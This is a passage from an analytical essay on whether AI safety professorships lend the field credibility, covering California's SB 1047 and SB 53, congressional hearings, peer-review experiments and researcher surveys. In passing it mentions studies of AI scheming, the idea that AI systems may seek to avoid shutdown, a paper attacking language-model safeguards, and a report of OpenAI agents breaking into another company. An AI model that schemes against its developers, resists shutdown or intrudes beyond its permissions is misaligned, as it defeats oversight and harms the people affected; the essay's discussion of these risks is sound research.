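Disagreement of this kind makes each additional credible supporter less persuasive. Suppose a legislator sees a 50% chance that a safety bill is worth passing, and a professor's endorsement doubles the odds, raising her estimate to 67%. If she has already watched equally eminent professors argue for and against the bill, she may conclude that eminence is a poor guide to the question. Another endorsement might then multiply the odds by only 1.2, raising her estimate from 50% to about 55%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an opposing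 expert can both offset a supporting one and make later experts less persuasive.

This reasoning applies to professors who join a side that already has some. A side with none would gain a great deal from its first, if only because its opponents could no longer claim that every serious researcher agreed with them. Supporters of SB 1047 already had several, so a fifth signature on the letter would have made little difference, though a professor whom both sides trusted might have had more effect.

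### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by academics to study how the state should regulate the most advanced models. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of a think tank and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in June 2025. Of the 23 people who wrote or advised on it, 20 had a university affiliation, though many of those 20 were not professors.

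The report sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". They call for companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and for legal protection for whistleblowers, third-party evaluation of models and a system for reporting harmful incidents. The report neither supports nor opposes any bill.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a bill by Wiener that was narrower than SB 1047. Comparing the two bills gives some idea of what the academics contributed.

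| Measure the report favoured | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety practices | Yes | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation by third parties | Yes, compulsory audits | No |

Everything in the left-hand column was already in the bill that Newsom had vetoed, so Wiener didn't need the academics for ideas. They seem to have helped make some of his ideas acceptable to the governor, which is closer to a credibility return than a research return.

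The order of events supports this reading. According to the California Legislature's (2025) digest, an early version of SB 53 only declared an intention to pass safeguards that might include the working group's findings. Wiener added the requirements on disclosure and incident reporting in July 2025, the month after the group's final report. In the finished law, the Legislature finds that the group "has recommended sound principles". When Newsom signed it, his office announced that the law built on the report's recommendations (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

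Politicians like to credit experts, so these acknowledgements are weaker evidence than the timing. While Senator Scott Wiener's bill awaited the governor's signature, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, said that it "enacts recommendations" of the governor's own advisers. Wiener had every reason to say so. Governor Newsom had also chosen the group's leaders, one of whom had opposed the earlier bill that Newsom had just vetoed.

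Industry also shaped the law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it "a pared-down successor" to SB 1047. Late amendments listed by the California Legislature removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept companies' assessments of models for internal use out of public view. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, though none of the report's eight principles called for a smaller fine.

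Academic advice is more likely to have changed a decision in this case than in any of the others. Within a year of vetoing a set of safety measures, the governor signed many of them, and an academic report he had requested came out in between. But his veto message had already said that safety protocols must be adopted, so the report may have affected when and how California acted more than whether it did.

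The leaders of the working group were not safety faculty. Li is best known for computer vision, and Chayes for the mathematics of networks. Research on catastrophic risk reached the group's report partly through Bengio, because Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's capabilities and risks on the first edition of his international report. They borrowed its idea of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then used the same phrase in its analysis of SB 53. A safety professor can evidently influence a law through more conventional colleagues, much as legislators in the studies follow better-informed members of their own chamber.

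The working group also avoided some of SB 1047's problems. Li was one of its leaders, and the reviewers of its draft included Narayanan, as well as Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter supporting the bill. Reviewing the draft did not mean endorsing it, but their involvement made it harder for a politician to counter the report by citing an eminent professor whom the group had ignored.

In September 2026, a year after SB 53 left out third-party evaluation, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up independent organisations to assess AI systems. According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, the law enacts one of the group's main recommendations. The scheme is voluntary, whereas SB 1047, which Russell and Bengio supported, would have made audits compulsory. On this measure, the academics' report has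 so far produced a good deal less than that bill would have.

### Congress and the company heads

Congress has been more willing to hear from professors about AI than to pass the laws they want. In 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee began a series of hearings on AI oversight. Five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings came from companies (OpenAI, IBM, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft). The other four were Bengio, Russell, the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology.

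Nine witnesses before one subcommittee are too few to give a rate for Congress as a whole. In a much larger count, Thomas Maher and colleagues found that social scientists testified to Congress 15,506 times between 1946 and 2016, increasingly on behalf of think tanks. AI researchers may not follow the same trend, but it is a reason not to assume that expert testimony has to come from a university.

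The senators who led the subcommittee, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law in September 2023 that included licences for advanced AI. Russell and Bengio, whom the subcommittee had invited and who had called for strong regulation that July, may have influenced the text, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed licensing at the first hearing in May. Congress didn't pass the framework, and two years later the California Governor's Office was still complaining that the federal government had failed to enact comprehensive AI policy.

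By September 2026 company heads had access that few professors could match. The Associated Press reported that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September. The council had heard from Li and LeCun on the same subject in December 2024. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

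Academics still had some access. That month Hinton briefed members of Congress behind closed doors. He had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, so legislators could hear from someone who knew the industry and no longer worked for it. But a private briefing produces no public text, so outsiders can tell that he was invited but not what influence he had.

The Security Council's decision to hear from company heads in September is stronger evidence against the value of a university post than the accord companies signed that month. Professors could not have signed the accord, however credible they were, because only the companies could promise to change how they run their laboratories. But the Security Council wanted information and advice, which professors can also give. It heard from people whom EU rules would have barred from the EU's scientific panel, presumably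 because it wanted their inside knowledge. If governments come to value inside knowledge more than independence, safety faculty will lose influence.

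## What safety professors change in peer review

Officials mostly come across AI safety research in reports and briefings. Other machine learning researchers see it as papers, and they decide through peer review which papers their conferences accept. A professor could influence those decisions by putting a known name on a paper, reviewing other people's work, or helping to choose the topics a conference asks for. The best studies of reviewers come from web search, finance and medicine, so they are only a rough guide to how reviewers treat safety papers.

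### How a conference selects papers

Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, which usually accept or reject a paper without the rounds of revision that a journal allows. The organisers first issue a call for papers, which lists the subjects they want. They may also set up a separate track for a subject, with its own chairs and criteria. Once the papers are in, reviewers often say which ones they would like to read, a step called bidding. Each paper goes to a few reviewers, who score it. A more senior researcher, often called an area chair, leads a discussion among them and recommends a decision, and the programme chairs make the final one.

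In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote a paper, but the authors don't know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. The leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, use double-blind review.

These conferences are now very large. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) holds a yearly conference on all branches of AI. The main track of its January 2026 meeting received nearly 29,000 papers, about 23,000 of which went to review, and the programme committee had over 28,000 members (AAAI, 2026).

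### A known name on the paper

*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an experiment at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining that had always used single-blind review. The organisers were considering a change, so they split the reviewers at random into two groups and showed the authors' names and employers to only one of them. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group. Tomkins and colleagues used the scores from reviewers who couldn't see names as a measure of each paper's quality, then tested whether the other reviewers gave some authors higher scores than that measure would predict.

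The odds of a positive review were 1.63 times as high if the paper had a famous author, defined as someone with at least 100 publications and three earlier papers at the conference. A top-50 university multiplied the odds by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. If a quarter of reviewers would have liked a paper without any of these advantages, the university's name would raise that share to about 35%, and the company's to about 41%.

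The university figure comes closest to measuring how an author's position affects peer review, because the calculation accounts separately for the author's fame. But it applies only to top universities. Papers written mostly by academics had odds only 1.07 times as high as other papers, which could easily be chance, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Companies also did at least as well as universities. WSDM's reviewers showed no sign of marking down papers from Google, though an official may suspect a company scientist of having an interest in the result. On these figures, a safety researcher who left a leading AI company for a professorship would gain nothing with reviewers.

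The true effects may be smaller than these estimates. Two reviewers give only a rough measure of a paper's quality, and at WSDM the scores of two reviewers who couldn't see names had a correlation of 0.38. If papers from top universities were better in ways that those two reviewers missed, the reviewers who saw names might have scored them higher because they were better. But Tomkins and colleagues thought they were more likely to have underestimated the effects, because even the reviewers who could see names received papers with the names removed and had to look at the reviewing website to find them. The experiment also ended before the final decisions.

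An older experiment is evidence against a bonus for academics. Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers at an economics journal to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues' summary, authors at the best and weakest institutions did about equally well either way, while those at middling institutions, in foreign countries or outside academia did better when reviewers could see their names.

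In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem of measuring quality by having hundreds of people review the same finance paper. It was by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited more than 3,300 researchers to review it. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name. The table gives the recommendations of the 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before learning who wrote it.

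| Author shown | Reject | Accept, or accept after minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

These differences are much larger than any at WSDM, but they are entirely due to who the author was, not where he worked. Smith and Inoua worked at the same institute at Chapman University in California, which is partly why Huber and colleagues chose them. Funding a chair doesn't give its holder a Nobel Prize like Smith's. Reviewers might treat Yoshua Bengio as they treated Smith, but a new assistant professor of AI safety would start out much closer to Inoua's position.

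Fame also helped attract reviewers. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. Reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were milder than those who found out afterwards. When the analysis included them, the penalty for being unknown was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage remained.

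Double-blind review should remove most of this. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 21,535 articles at 71 computer science conferences and found that newcomers to a conference wrote a smaller share of its papers when reviewers could see authors' names. It compared different conferences, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Anonymous review doesn't always hide who wrote a paper. Tomkins and colleagues cite research in which software identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the author had at least 100 earlier publications. Researchers also post preprints, full drafts that carry their names, often before a conference has finished reviewing them. Huber and colleagues kept their paper off the internet until their experiment was over so that reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it. A safety professor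 whose preprints people notice may therefore keep some advantage at NeurIPS. A well-known researcher at a company or a non-profit institute may keep it too, so this advantage is a poor reason to fund a professorship.

### A seat among the reviewers

A professor may do more for AI safety by reviewing other people's papers, since a reviewer who knows the subject might recognise good work that others would dismiss. The same reviewer might also favour AI safety papers regardless of merit. The economist Danielle Li separated these two effects in a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research.

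Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, matched almost 100,000 grant applications to the panels that judged them. She counted a panel member as related to an applicant if the member had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Applicants whom many reviewers cite are probably better scientists, so a simple comparison would have confused favouritism with merit. Panels have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who have similar qualifications but less influence. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same number of related reviewers but different numbers of permanent members among them.

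Each additional permanent member who was related to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, which would take a 20% chance to about 20.6%. An improvement of a quarter of a standard deviation in the quality of the application had the same effect. This comparison makes the effect of related members sound larger than it is, because quality, which Li measured by the publications and citations that followed, also had little effect on funding.

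Related reviewers were biased, but they were also better judges of quality. Among applicants related to at least one permanent member, the link between quality and funding was over 50% stronger. Li estimated that treating these applicants as unrelated would lower the quality of the research that the NIH funds by 2–3%. The published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

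Other studies disagree about whether reviewers favour their own field. Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, found that Chinese researchers with a connection to a panel member were more likely to win grants from the country's main science foundation. But *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded reviews that found reviewers were harsher on applicants whose work was closer to their own. Safety faculty may likewise be the first to notice that a safety paper repeats an old result or tests its method on a toy problem. Such scrutiny would help strong safety papers and hurt weak ones, with no clear effect on how many are accepted.

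For Li's result to apply to AI safety, ordinary reviewers would have to undervalue good safety papers because they don't know the subject. Otherwise an expert would have little to correct. The papers would also have to reach safety professors, which bidding makes likely but doesn't guarantee on a committee of 28,000. The professors would then have to sway the other reviewers. A permanent member of an NIH panel can build up authority because the panel meets several times a year and votes together, whereas the reviewers of a conference paper may never have met. Where reviewers aren't supposed to know who wrote a paper, any favouritism has to be based on its topic.

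Even if all of this holds, one reviewer affects few papers. WSDM typically gave each reviewer six to ten. A professor who reviewed eight of the 23,000 papers at AAAI's 2026 conference would have a say in about one in 3,000, shared with each paper's other reviewers. Reviewing also doesn't require a professorship. AAAI had more than 28,000 places to fill and must have relied heavily on doctoral students and company researchers, so little of what a safety professor achieves as an ordinary reviewer comes from holding the post.

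Li's worry about favouritism is more relevant to senior posts, which are scarcer and carry more influence. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she compared a field that favours its own members to an "old boys club" and warned that outsiders may choose not to enter it. AI safety would suffer from that reputation more than most fields, because safety faculty are there partly to bring in people who aren't already convinced.

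### Deciding what the conference asks for

In June 2025, AAAI (2025) invited papers for a special track on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. The chairs were Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Lindsay Sanneman of MIT and Sarath Sreedharan of Colorado State University. Hadfield-Menell, the Berkeley graduate whose hiring Russell had singled out, was co-chairing a track at one of the world's largest AI conferences within about four years of starting his post.

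The call for papers is unusually direct about legitimacy. One stated aim is for researchers to take alignment as seriously as making AI more capable. Its topics include how to supervise increasingly capable systems and how to control systems that surpass people in some respects. Authors could choose "Superintelligence" from the list of keywords, so a doctoral student who might once have left the word out of her abstract could now submit her paper under it.

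The track also changed what reviewers looked for. Its criteria resembled those of the main conference, but reviewers also had to judge whether a paper addressed a central problem in making AI safe and aligned with human values, and whether it engaged with earlier work on alignment. In the main track, a reviewer who thinks the whole subject is misguided can hold it against the paper, whereas this track required papers to be on that subject.

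AAAI (2026) lists at least 97 accepted papers. Their relevance to preventing serious harm varies widely. One examines how confirmation bias could undermine human supervision of AI. Another, co-written by Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, attacks the safeguards that developers put around language models. A third, on the moral competence of language models, was co-written by Seth Lazar, who had publicly doubted that extinction risk deserved priority. Others test models on writing Chinese essays, recognising colours and solving CAPTCHAs. The word "alignment" evidently attracted researchers who wouldn't say they work on AI safety. This may help the subject gain acceptance, but it means 97 overstates the number of papers on catastrophic risk.

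AAAI does not appear to have published the number of submissions to the track, so it is unclear whether alignment papers had an easier time there than in the main conference. Many of the 97 would presumably have appeared elsewhere without it. The track therefore matters less for the number of papers it adds than for showing publicly that a major scientific association wants this work. A separate track could weaken that signal if researchers came to see it as less important than the main conference. Russell's group instead sent papers to the general programmes of selective conferences, where they competed with papers on all topics. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR still handle most safety papers this way.

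It is also hard to know how much the professors were responsible for. The call lists the track's chairs but not who proposed it. AAAI had also run an alignment track at its 2025 conference, when the programme chairs were Julie Shah of MIT and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. By then the subject was popular enough that somebody might well have started such a track even if there had been no safety professors. But the track needed chairs who knew the field and whom AAAI trusted to choose papers, and a few years earlier hardly any professors fitted that description.

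A university post seems to matter more for chairing a track or conference than for reviewing. The three chairs of the alignment track all worked at universities, as did both programme chairs in each of the two years. Other conferences are less academic, and at least one of WSDM's 2017 programme chairs worked at Google. Still, of the ways a professor can influence peer review, helping to run a track is the most likely to depend on the post itself, and it affects a hundred papers at a time, compared with eight for a reviewer.

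### Publishing outside peer review

None of this influence matters much if safety researchers don't submit their work. Many publish mainly as preprints or on LessWrong, an online forum popular with people who worry about AI. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports their reasons and is critical of the result. (Transformer, a publication about AI, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research it was criticising.)

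Two complaints about peer review are that it is too slow for such a fast-moving field and that it is done badly. Reviewing is hard, unpaid work, and some reviewers now hand it to ChatGPT, a practice ICML has condemned in its publication rules. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed less flattering reasons for avoiding peer review in a 2023 LessWrong post. Safety researchers outside universities had told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them.

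Good evidence supports the complaint about quality. Tomkins and colleagues report that when NeurIPS sent some submissions through two separate committees, the results implied that a second committee would have accepted only 38–64% of the papers the first had chosen. The finance experiment is even more damaging, since most reviewers would reject a paper under one name, while most would accept the same paper, with few or no changes, under another. Someone who wants to know whether a safety result is correct would often learn more from a day with a colleague who knows the method than from three referees.

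The complaint about speed is weaker, because researchers can post a preprint immediately and submit the same paper to a conference. Writing it properly and answering the reviewers still takes them time, but readers don't have to wait. A professor can also teach people how to write machine learning papers, and has reason to, because students need publications to get jobs.

Safety researchers need peer review and credibility more than a field that writes only for its own members, because they want companies to change how they build systems and governments to regulate them. Most of the people who would have to agree are not on LessWrong, and some find the forum off-putting. Krueger wrote that claims made there had led some established academics to think its users were very confident and knew very little.

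Outsiders can also catch mistakes that insiders share. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its developers, to attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They argue that a small, overlapping group of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers from the safety community rediscover already published methods. An outside reviewer could quickly point out the earlier work.

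The alternatives to peer review also have gatekeepers. Members of the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admit only people whose work they have come to trust, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. In companies, the gatekeepers may have other interests. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed research papers before publication and mostly commented on how the work would look. A professor can publish an embarrassing result without consulting such staff.

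The main argument for peer review is that it earns the trust of people who can't judge the work themselves. Transformer cites a Pew survey in which the vast majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public's interest, and suggests that safety researchers gave up some of this trust when they built their own system. That may be true, but the survey measured confidence in scientists, not in peer-reviewed papers. In Doberstein's experiment, putting the University of Toronto's name on a think tank's report was enough to raise its rating. Officials may therefore trust a professor's preprint nearly as much as a published paper, in which case the trust comes from the professorship and peer review adds little.

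Peer review probably matters more for credibility with other machine learning researchers, who know which conferences are selective and use them to judge job candidates. They know reviews are unreliable, so one accepted paper shouldn't impress them much, but a steady record at selective conferences is harder to attribute to luck. Safety faculty have to build such a record to win tenure, whereas a researcher at a non-profit can do without one. The post therefore gives them a reason to present safety research to people who aren't already convinced it matters.

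However, a paper can pass review without anyone checking its result. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety research needs stricter standards than the rest of machine learning because it has to show that something will not happen. A system that behaves well 99.9% of the time would be a success in most of the field, but a safety researcher needs to know about the remaining 0.1%. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with a sample this small, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%.

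He proposes a code of eight principles, with a scoring system that conferences, funders and laboratories could apply. Researchers have little reason to adopt the code alone, since those who spend months having their work checked will publish less than those who don't. The chairs of a track could solve this by asking everyone who submits to follow it. AAAI's criteria for its alignment track require sufficient evaluation but not independent checks. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues, or their successors, could add a requirement for independent checks if enough people were available to do them.

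Reviewers can do less about some other gaps in safety research. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them academics, about why so few studies in the field involve human participants. Technical researchers valued such studies less than their sociotechnical colleagues did, and some of the students interviewed said their supervisors discouraged such work. But when respondents rated obstacles from 0 to 4, lack of time scored 2.6 and lack of money 2.3, while the effect on their chances of publication scored 1. A safety professor who persuaded every reviewer to welcome these studies would remove one of the smaller obstacles, and might do more by raising money for them.

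## Why machine learning researchers began to take safety seriously

Machine learning researchers are more willing to discuss and work on safety than they were ten years ago. If safety professors persuaded them, the credibility return on those posts has been large, because these researchers build the systems, review the papers and supervise the students. But AI also improved enormously over the same decade, and many researchers may have changed their minds because of what they saw the models do. If so, a donor who pays for another professorship shouldn't expect it to cause a similar change.

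Timing helps to tell the two explanations apart. Language models can't have caused a change of opinion that came before they were impressive, and a small number of professors are unlikely to have caused a sudden shift just after a famous model appeared.

### From taboo to ordinary research topic

David Krueger, the University of Montreal professor who listed safety researchers' reasons for avoiding peer review, was working in the field as attitudes changed. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that when he began his studies, he was already worried that superintelligent AI (AI much more capable than people at almost everything) could cause human extinction. He hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that they weren't really thinking about it. He said the subject was taboo for most of his time in the field, and researchers "feared for their careers if they talked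 about it".

By his account, other researchers were at first unaware of the idea, then hostile to it, and then grudgingly accepted safety as a research topic. Some students accepted it before their supervisors did. He kept meeting people at conferences who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors had told them it was a waste of time. He had seen the same thing happen in the early days of deep learning.

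Krueger thinks the supervisors changed their minds mainly because alignment proved useful. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had learned to continue a piece of text. It could often summarise an article or write code, but getting it to do so took skill, because a plausible continuation of a question isn't always an answer. Methods from alignment research helped turn this erratic text generator into a product that follows instructions. In reward modelling, for example, people compare a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the original system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Alignment became commercially valuable, and within a few years most of the field treated it as a core technical problem.

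The field first accepted a version of safety that left out the risk of human extinction. Krueger says the usual attitude was that there was obviously an alignment problem, but not one that threatened humanity's existence. Researchers who worried about extinction would hint at it and see how others reacted. Krueger had mixed feelings about his subject's new popularity because he thought reward modelling did little to make systems trustworthy.

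From 2021, and more often in 2022, professors who had been in the field as long as Krueger began to ask him what they should do about the risk of extinction. The models had alarmed them, and they turned to a colleague who had been talking about the subject for years. This fits Dafoe's idea that credibility is an asset with no value until somebody needs it. Without people like Krueger, these professors might have been just as worried but had nobody in their own field to ask.

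Krueger has a personal stake in this history. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) names him as chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, and in his own account he was right early. However, he gives most of the credit to a commercial technology and little to professors like himself, which one wouldn't expect if his memory were self-serving. Russell, by contrast, believes his own group's papers helped to make safety respectable.

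### When opinion moved

Surveys can check part of Krueger's story. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led the same survey of AI researchers four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest round ran in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the survey drew 1,580 usable responses from people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% of those invited replied.

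One question asks for the year by which there is an even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The typical answer was 2061 in 2016 and 2059 in 2022. It then fell to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Researchers' expectations had barely moved in six years, and then came forward by 12 years in one. ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and no safety professor did anything nearly as conspicuous that year. (AI Impacts also went from two publication venues to six in 2023, which may explain a little of the jump.)

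Researchers' opinions about safety seem to have shifted before their expectations of when powerful AI would arrive. In 2016, 49% of the researchers surveyed thought that AI safety should have a higher priority. In September and October 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked a similar question of 524 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and 68% thought so, as reported in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2024, 72% wanted more safety research. On these figures, most of the rise came before GPT-3, which fits poorly with Krueger's account.

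But the 2019 respondents may have meant something else by safety. Zhang and colleagues, who included Dafoe, described AI safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. They had changed the definition since 2016, and they acknowledged that this might explain some of the rise. A researcher who thought extinction was science fiction could support safety in this sense. The respondents put the safety of self-driving cars among the five most important problems for companies and governments to manage. They rated value alignment, which is closer to Russell's work, as less important than the American public did. By 2019 they had come to support safety work without sharing the main concern of safety faculty.

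According to AI Impacts' FAQ on its survey methodology, the median chance researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, the same as in 2023. So the median researcher privately gave that chance to something about as bad as extinction at a time when, by Krueger's account, researchers feared for their careers if they mentioned extinction.

If both are right, researchers' beliefs changed less before 2023 than their willingness to express them in public. Respected professors could plausibly have helped to make these views legitimate. A junior researcher who privately thinks the risk is 5% may keep quiet if she believes she is the only one. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Krueger initiated, showed her that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers shared her concern. This is the best argument that academics changed their colleagues'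 behaviour. However, the statement came about six months after ChatGPT and might have attracted far fewer signatures without it.

Speaking out about AI risk no longer seems to require a professorship. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that the leading companies were racing to build systems they couldn't control. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Neither had tenure to protect him. A professor could do more to legitimize AI safety when the subject was taboo than now, when company employees discuss it in the newspapers.

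The median estimate of the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the December 2024 survey. The doubling overstates the change because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median can double when a fairly small group moves from 5% to 10%. In 2023, 38% to 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question's wording. In 2024, 51% did across three wordings combined.

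### How far to trust the surveys

AI Impacts has received money from Effective Altruism Funds, a grant-maker whose supporters often worry about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some researchers thought this funding might have influenced the questions. People who already worry about AI may also be more willing to take part. AI Impacts answers this second concern well. Its invitations did not mention risk, and in 2023 about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median answer was 5% both for respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines and for everyone else.

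Someone who has barely thought about a question has little reason to say 5% instead of 1%, and some respondents may use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". The estimates are good evidence that most researchers don't dismiss the danger, but not of how large it is or how much anybody has thought about it.

AI researchers seem to worry more about other harms than about extinction. In summer 2024, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, and only 3% gave answers about existential risk. The response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey. Among AI Impacts' own respondents in December 2024, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI's potential to spread false information, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. They also split evenly over the pace of development, with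 34% preferring it to go faster and 34% slower. Colleagues who agree with safety faculty that safety matters may therefore disagree with them about which harms to prevent and how.

Playtech's Romanian report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes the newest survey, an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the publication Cybernews ran between 1 and 9 October 2026. Almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced systems to slow down. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. With so few respondents, the margin of error on the 40% is nearly ten points either way, even if Cybernews reached a fair cross-section of the field. The poll also followed a summer in which OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, so if concern has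 risen since 2024, the behaviour of AI systems is again the obvious explanation.

### Does the messenger matter?

Many researchers know little about the arguments that safety faculty have spent years developing. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Field ran it as a summer fellowship project, probably in 2024. He asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Yet 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

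Researchers can evidently take AI safety seriously without knowing the literature, which suggests that many of them began to worry because of the models or the news rather than safety professors' papers. For example, several years after Russell's group published its work on the off-switch problem, 35% of respondents in Field's survey still agreed that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly.

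Field's own conclusion is more favourable to teaching. He suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because the experts who knew the least about safety concepts were also the least concerned. Only 15% of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

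If ignorance causes scepticism, a professor who teaches these concepts could reduce scepticism. But the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was only −0.23, so differences in one account for about 5% of the variation in the other. Roughly ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, who naturally know the terms and worry about the risks, and they may produce much of that correlation. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about safety. AI Impacts found no sign that people who had thought little about the subject gave lower estimates of extinction risk, although thinking about it isn't the same as knowing the research.

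A better test is to give researchers something to read and record their responses. In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns tried this in a small pilot with 28 people who had published at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR the year before. They all read the same eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked and agreed with each one, and how informative it was.

Participants preferred technical pieces written by machine learning researchers for other machine learning researchers. They ranked a series of essays by Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley, first, followed by a talk by Gates about interviews with AI researchers and an article by Sam Bowman, a professor at New York University. Work by Russell and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, tied. Pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked at Open Philanthropy, ranked last. In their comments, participants asked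 to hear from AI researchers and to see more empirical evidence, and they objected to philosophical arguments and the emphasis on extinction.

The ratings would look much the same whether readers cared only about the author's field or only about the content, because the author, the style and the content all varied together. We therefore can't conclude from them that machine learning researchers listen to their own professors. Steinhardt is a machine learning professor, and he wrote about how models' behaviour changes as they grow, which his readers could connect with their own work. Carlsmith is a philosopher, and his talk was about AI systems that seek power and endanger humanity.

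The ratings also didn't follow seniority. Russell was the most eminent academic on the list, but he ranked behind an assistant professor and behind Gates, who wasn't an AI researcher. Russell's essay dated from 2014 and may have suffered from its age. Participants may have been polite about Gates's talk because he was running the study. Small differences in rank mean little with 28 readers who all went through the pieces in a set order. Gates and Burns also measured approval, not whether anyone changed their mind about the risk.

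Field went further by assigning the readings at random and asking participants for their views before and after. They read an essay by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. They rated Russell's essay most favourably, but none of the readings changed their views by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each text also had a different author, so Russell's better rating may be due to his arguments rather than his credibility.

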